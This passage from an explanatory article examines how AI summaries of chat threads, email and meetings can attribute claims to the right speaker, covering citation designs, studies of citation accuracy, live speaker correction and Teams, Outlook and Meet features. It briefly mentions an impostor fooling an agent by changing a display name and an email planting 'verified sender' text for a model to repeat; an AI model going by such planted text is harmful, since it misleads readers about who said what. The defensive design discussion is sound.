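4. A second model, or a second request to the same one, checks whether the cited message supports the claim. It also receives the messages just before it, for context.
5. The software shows the claims that pass, each with a link to its message.

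For the example thread, the result could look like this:

| What the model writes | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| SENDER-1 said that, according to Legal, the team can't ship before the 14th. | Priya (09:02) said that, according to Legal, the team can't ship before the 14th. |
| SENDER-2 said the fix could be ready by Friday. | Tom (09:05) said the fix could be ready by Friday. |
| SENDER-3 proposed planning for the 14th. | Priya (09:07) proposed planning for the 14th. |
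| SENDER-4 denied agreeing to the 14th and reported hearing the 21st from Tom. | Dana (11:30) denied agreeing to the 14th and reported hearing the 21st from Tom. |
| SENDER-5 asked for the 21st. | Tom (15:10) asked for the 21st. |

The model has to copy "Legal" in the first claim and "Tom" in the fourth from the message text instead of using placeholders, because neither sent the cited message. Code can check only that the names occur in that text. If the company had two Toms, code couldn't determine which one Dana meant.

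Parts of this design already exist. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had a model describe basketball games using placeholders for fields in a table of statistics, and code inserted the values. Over 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field, and people checked the text about 20% faster. A wrong placeholder could still go unnoticed if two fields held the same value. A table of statistics is easier to cite than a conversation, because each field has a label and a single meaning.

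Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that works on ordinary text. A developer can divide a transcript into blocks, for example one per message, and Claude cites the blocks by number. Code then extracts the cited text, so Claude doesn't retype it. According to Anthropic, the feature never cites a document or location that the developer didn't supply. But it doesn't guarantee a citation for every extracted value, so the developer's code has to check for missing ones.

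### What the guarantee covers

When a summary names the sender of a message, the software can guarantee that the name is the one registered to the account that sent the cited message, and that the time is when that account sent it. Because code looks up the account number, an outsider can't pass as Tom by changing a display name, as the impostor did with the agent Ash.

The guarantee covers only the account, so someone else using Tom's unlocked laptop would still appear as Tom. It also doesn't show that Tom has the authority to set the release date.

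The model can still make most of the mistakes it could make before:

| Model's mistake | What the reader gets | Would the second check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites message 5 for the proposal of the 14th | "Tom (15:10) proposed planning for the 14th." | Probably, since message 5 asks for the 21st |
| Leaves Legal out of the first claim | "Priya (09:02) ruled out shipping before the 14th." | Only if it looks for reported speech |
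| Stops after message 3 | Priya's proposal as the latest news | No, because message 3 supports the claim |
| Skips message 4 | No mention of Dana's objection | No, because there is no claim to check |

The first mistake shows that the design can make a false claim look more reliable than it would in a vague sentence, because code adds a real name and an exact time.

The second check has a simpler task than the judges that look for swapped speakers, because it only has to decide whether message 5 contains a proposal to plan for the 14th and doesn't have to compare names. But a model still makes that decision, so the check can fail.

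Code can help with omissions by listing the messages that no claim cites. In a five-message thread, the list would immediately reveal Dana's message. In a channel with thousands of messages, the list would include nearly all of them, so the software would have to limit it, perhaps to replies in threads where the summary reports a decision.

Quotations need a separate check, because this one would pass "Dana quoted Tom as accepting the 28th" even if Dana had invented the quotation. Code could search the messages from Tom's account for the quoted words and link to any match. If there is no match, the summary should say only that Dana reported the quotation, since Tom might have written it somewhere the software can't search.

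For email, the software's guarantee is only as reliable as the authentication of the sender's address, and it doesn't cover quoted text. For meetings, the software would repeat any wrong speaker label.

### How often do citations support the claim?

The design depends on the model citing the right message. The most detailed recent figures come from a harder task, in which models search the web and write reports with links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. These are five of them, all since replaced by newer models:

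| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The first column resembles what code can guarantee for a chat summary, and the last column is closer to what the reader needs. A link that opens a relevant message can lead readers to trust the summary more than they should.

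The last column may be too pessimistic. Onweller and colleagues treated a link at the end of a passage as citing every uncited sentence before it, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all. They also failed any claim the judge was uncertain about. Other tests have produced very different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Giving each claim its own message number would at least avoid disputes over which sentences a citation covers.

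Having more material seems to make a model's claims much less likely to be supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained just as relevant.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of each component in three research systems with the material that component received. Two components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of the sampled sentences. One that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes include missing citations and unsupported statements.

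The 0.9% came from a component that ran on GPT-5 nano, a very small model. A narrow task may therefore matter more than a powerful model, although the systems also differed in other ways. The figures are approximate because the automatic checker agreed with people's labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

Several months of a busy channel are more like a pile of search results than a single document. A short thread is closer to a single document, so the software could summarize one thread at a time and then combine the claims, keeping their message numbers.

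Combining them can also introduce errors. In one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 84.7% of the mistakes in the final report arose in the component that assembled it. About 31% of that component's mistakes were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. Telling the component to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of another component's notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about five percentage points. The gain is modest, but it supports keeping the messages word for word, as SPEAKERMEM-R1 does.

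### Letting participants correct the labels

Better citations don't help a meeting summary if the speaker label is wrong. The participants know who spoke, and *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes a way to use their knowledge to correct the labels before the meeting ends.

Each participant first gives their name and records a few seconds of speech. The software then transcribes the meeting live and, after every ten utterances, shows a short summary of who contributed what. If the summary wrongly credits Priya with offering to have the fix ready by Friday, Dana could say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Priya who offered the fix, it was Tom." The wake word "Cobi" separates the correction from the conversation.

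A language model finds the passage Dana means and relabels only those words as Tom's, because the same part of the transcript may also contain someone else's words. If the speech lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, the software also saves it as another sample of Tom's voice to help it recognize him later in the meeting.

The researchers tested this on 16 AMI meetings. They also added a step that splits a stretch of transcript when it seems to contain more than one voice. The table shows speech credited to the wrong speaker as a share of speech time:

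| Version | Wrong speaker |
|---|---|
| Original system | 22.05% |
| Splitting mixed stretches, no corrections | 17.33% |
| Splitting and moving the corrected words | 17.67% |
| Splitting and saving new voice samples | 12.55% |
| All three | 10.43% |

The error rate fell by more than half, mainly because of the new voice samples. With them, one correction could prevent later mistakes that nobody had time to report. Moving the corrected words contributed little, and by itself it made the result slightly worse than splitting alone.

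These results are probably better than a real meeting would produce. GPT-4o played the participants and had the correct transcript, which let it spot errors that a busy person would miss. It issued a correction about every 105 seconds. In a check on eight other meetings, 78.9% of its corrections were right. The error rates also exclude overlapping speech, where diarization does worst.

In the only test with people, three of the researchers used a simpler version for 51 minutes. They made 13 corrections, and the software recognized nine. Making the corrections took nearly 8% of the time, which may be too disruptive for a casual chat but worthwhile in a meeting that assigns a lot of work.

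### Showing doubt

Some doubts will remain, and software can show them in the summary instead of choosing the likeliest name:

| Situation | What the summary could show |
|---|---|
| An unidentified voice in a meeting room | "Someone in the room said the fix could be ready by Friday." |
| An outsider using Tom's name | "Tom (unverified sender) asked to move the release to the 28th." |
| A quotation with no original | "Dana's email quotes Tom as accepting the 28th. No original found." |
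| A short message that settles a decision | Tom wrote, "Make it the 21st." |

Code should add the "unverified" mark and display it outside the message text. Otherwise, an outsider could write "verified sender" in an email, and the model might repeat it. The mark also needs to be rare, because readers would probably ignore a warning that appeared beside half the names.

A word-for-word quotation lets the reader judge whether Tom made a promise or only mentioned a possibility. Simon Willison describes a technique that software developer Matt Yeung calls Deterministic Quoting, in which the software copies quotations from the source so that the model can't alter them. But an exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context, such as the question that "Yes, I can" answered. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the excerpts in one system and 6.4% in another had lost context that a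 reader needed.

#### Do readers follow the links?

A link to the source message lets readers check a claim, but most readers probably won't check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how far they trusted the answers. They checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, although relevant ones increased it more. A link to the wrong message could therefore make a misattribution more convincing.

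In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but even then they opened only about 12% of them and hovered the mouse over about 22%. Both studies used general questions, and Tom may be more careful with a note that gives him a deadline. Still, a company shouldn't assume someone has checked the notes just because they contain links.

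Links can help a lot when people use them. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested software that displays AI summaries of medical notes beside the originals and highlights the source passage when a reader points at a phrase in the summary. Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4. They got 12.5% right without the highlighting and 70% right with it.

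The questions required people to notice a disagreement between the summary and the note, which gave them more reason to look than an ordinary reader has. Experts also judged only 129 of the 159 links completely correct. But the result supports showing the original wording next to the claim, especially when the claim assigns a task or reports a disagreement, so that a reader can compare the two without opening another window.

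### What Teams, Outlook and Meet offer

Microsoft Teams avoids guessing speakers' names by default. According to Microsoft's *Enable People Recognition on Teams Rooms*, it labels people who share a meeting room "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Voice and face recognition are off until an administrator turns them on, and they name only people who have created a profile. Microsoft's instructions for users explain that the AI notes credit unrecognized people's words to the room. This gives readers less information than a name would, but it is safer than naming the wrong person.

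After a meeting, people can put their own name on a passage in the transcript, but not anyone else's. This stops Priya from assigning an awkward promise to Tom, but she also can't correct the label on Tom's words if he doesn't do it himself. If diarization has merged Priya and Tom into "Speaker 1" and Priya uses the option to update every passage with that label, she could claim Tom's words without noticing. During a meeting, anyone can report that Teams has recognized the wrong person, and Teams then shows that person as a guest.

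Microsoft says that Outlook's summaries of email threads may include numbered citations that open the corresponding email. It mentions these citations in its instructions for computers and the web but not in those for phones.

Google Meet's notes have included timestamps since February 2025. In an example from Google (2025), "Sophie discussed the updated marketing plan" has a timestamp that links to that point in the transcript. The link helps readers catch a wrong name if the summarizer introduced it, but not if the transcript itself has the wrong speaker label.

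Google also describes a section for decisions, which marks each one as aligned, needing further discussion, disagreed or shelved. The release date in the example thread would fit "needs further discussion", so the label could prevent a summary from falsely reporting a consensus. But the label alone wouldn't show that Dana was the one who objected.

Google is testing a version that uses a nearby phone to take notes on an in-person conversation. Diarization is difficult in that setting, and Google doesn't say in its instructions whether the notes distinguish the speakers.

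### The price of knowing who said what

Careful attribution takes space. The five messages in the example thread contain 36 words, while the faithful summary at the start of this discussion has 61. Summarizing a longer conversation can save more words, but a name, a time and a phrase such as "according to Legal" still add several words to each claim. Software could shorten routine items and keep the full attribution for commitments, decisions and objections. Putting the details behind a link would save more space, but few readers would open it.

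Identifying who is speaking in a shared room usually requires a voice profile, which is biometric data. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* describes profiles that Teams can build from a user's ordinary speech over a couple of meetings, once the user agrees. Administrators can't export the profile. Users can delete it at any time, and Microsoft removes it after a year without use.

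Other notetakers may offer less control. Bussewitz reports that privacy advocates worry about companies creating voiceprints without consent. Someone could use a voiceprint to get into a bank account. Some companies also resell data from their notetakers or train AI models on confidential transcripts. Participants may not know a notetaker is present if a colleague brought a separate device.

The records can cause harm even when every name is right. Searchable notes could connect Dana with her objection for years, even though it might matter only for a day. Google Meet can send the notes to everyone invited, including people who didn't attend. Bussewitz also reports that a federal judge ordered a criminal defendant to hand over documents he had prepared for his lawyers because he had shared them with Claude. Lawyers worry that sharing a confidential conversation with a notetaker could have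 the same result, though the case didn't involve one.

A company can limit its records by not keeping meeting transcripts. Microsoft's *Intelligent meeting recap available without saving transcript* (2026) describes a Teams option, now available, that produces a summary without saving the transcript. Microsoft's *AI meeting recap without transcript to meet compliance policies* presents the option as a way for companies to follow their own rules on records. But if the summary credits Priya with Tom's promise, neither of them can check it against a transcript. A company could instead keep the transcript for a few weeks, long enough for people to dispute the notes, and then delete it.
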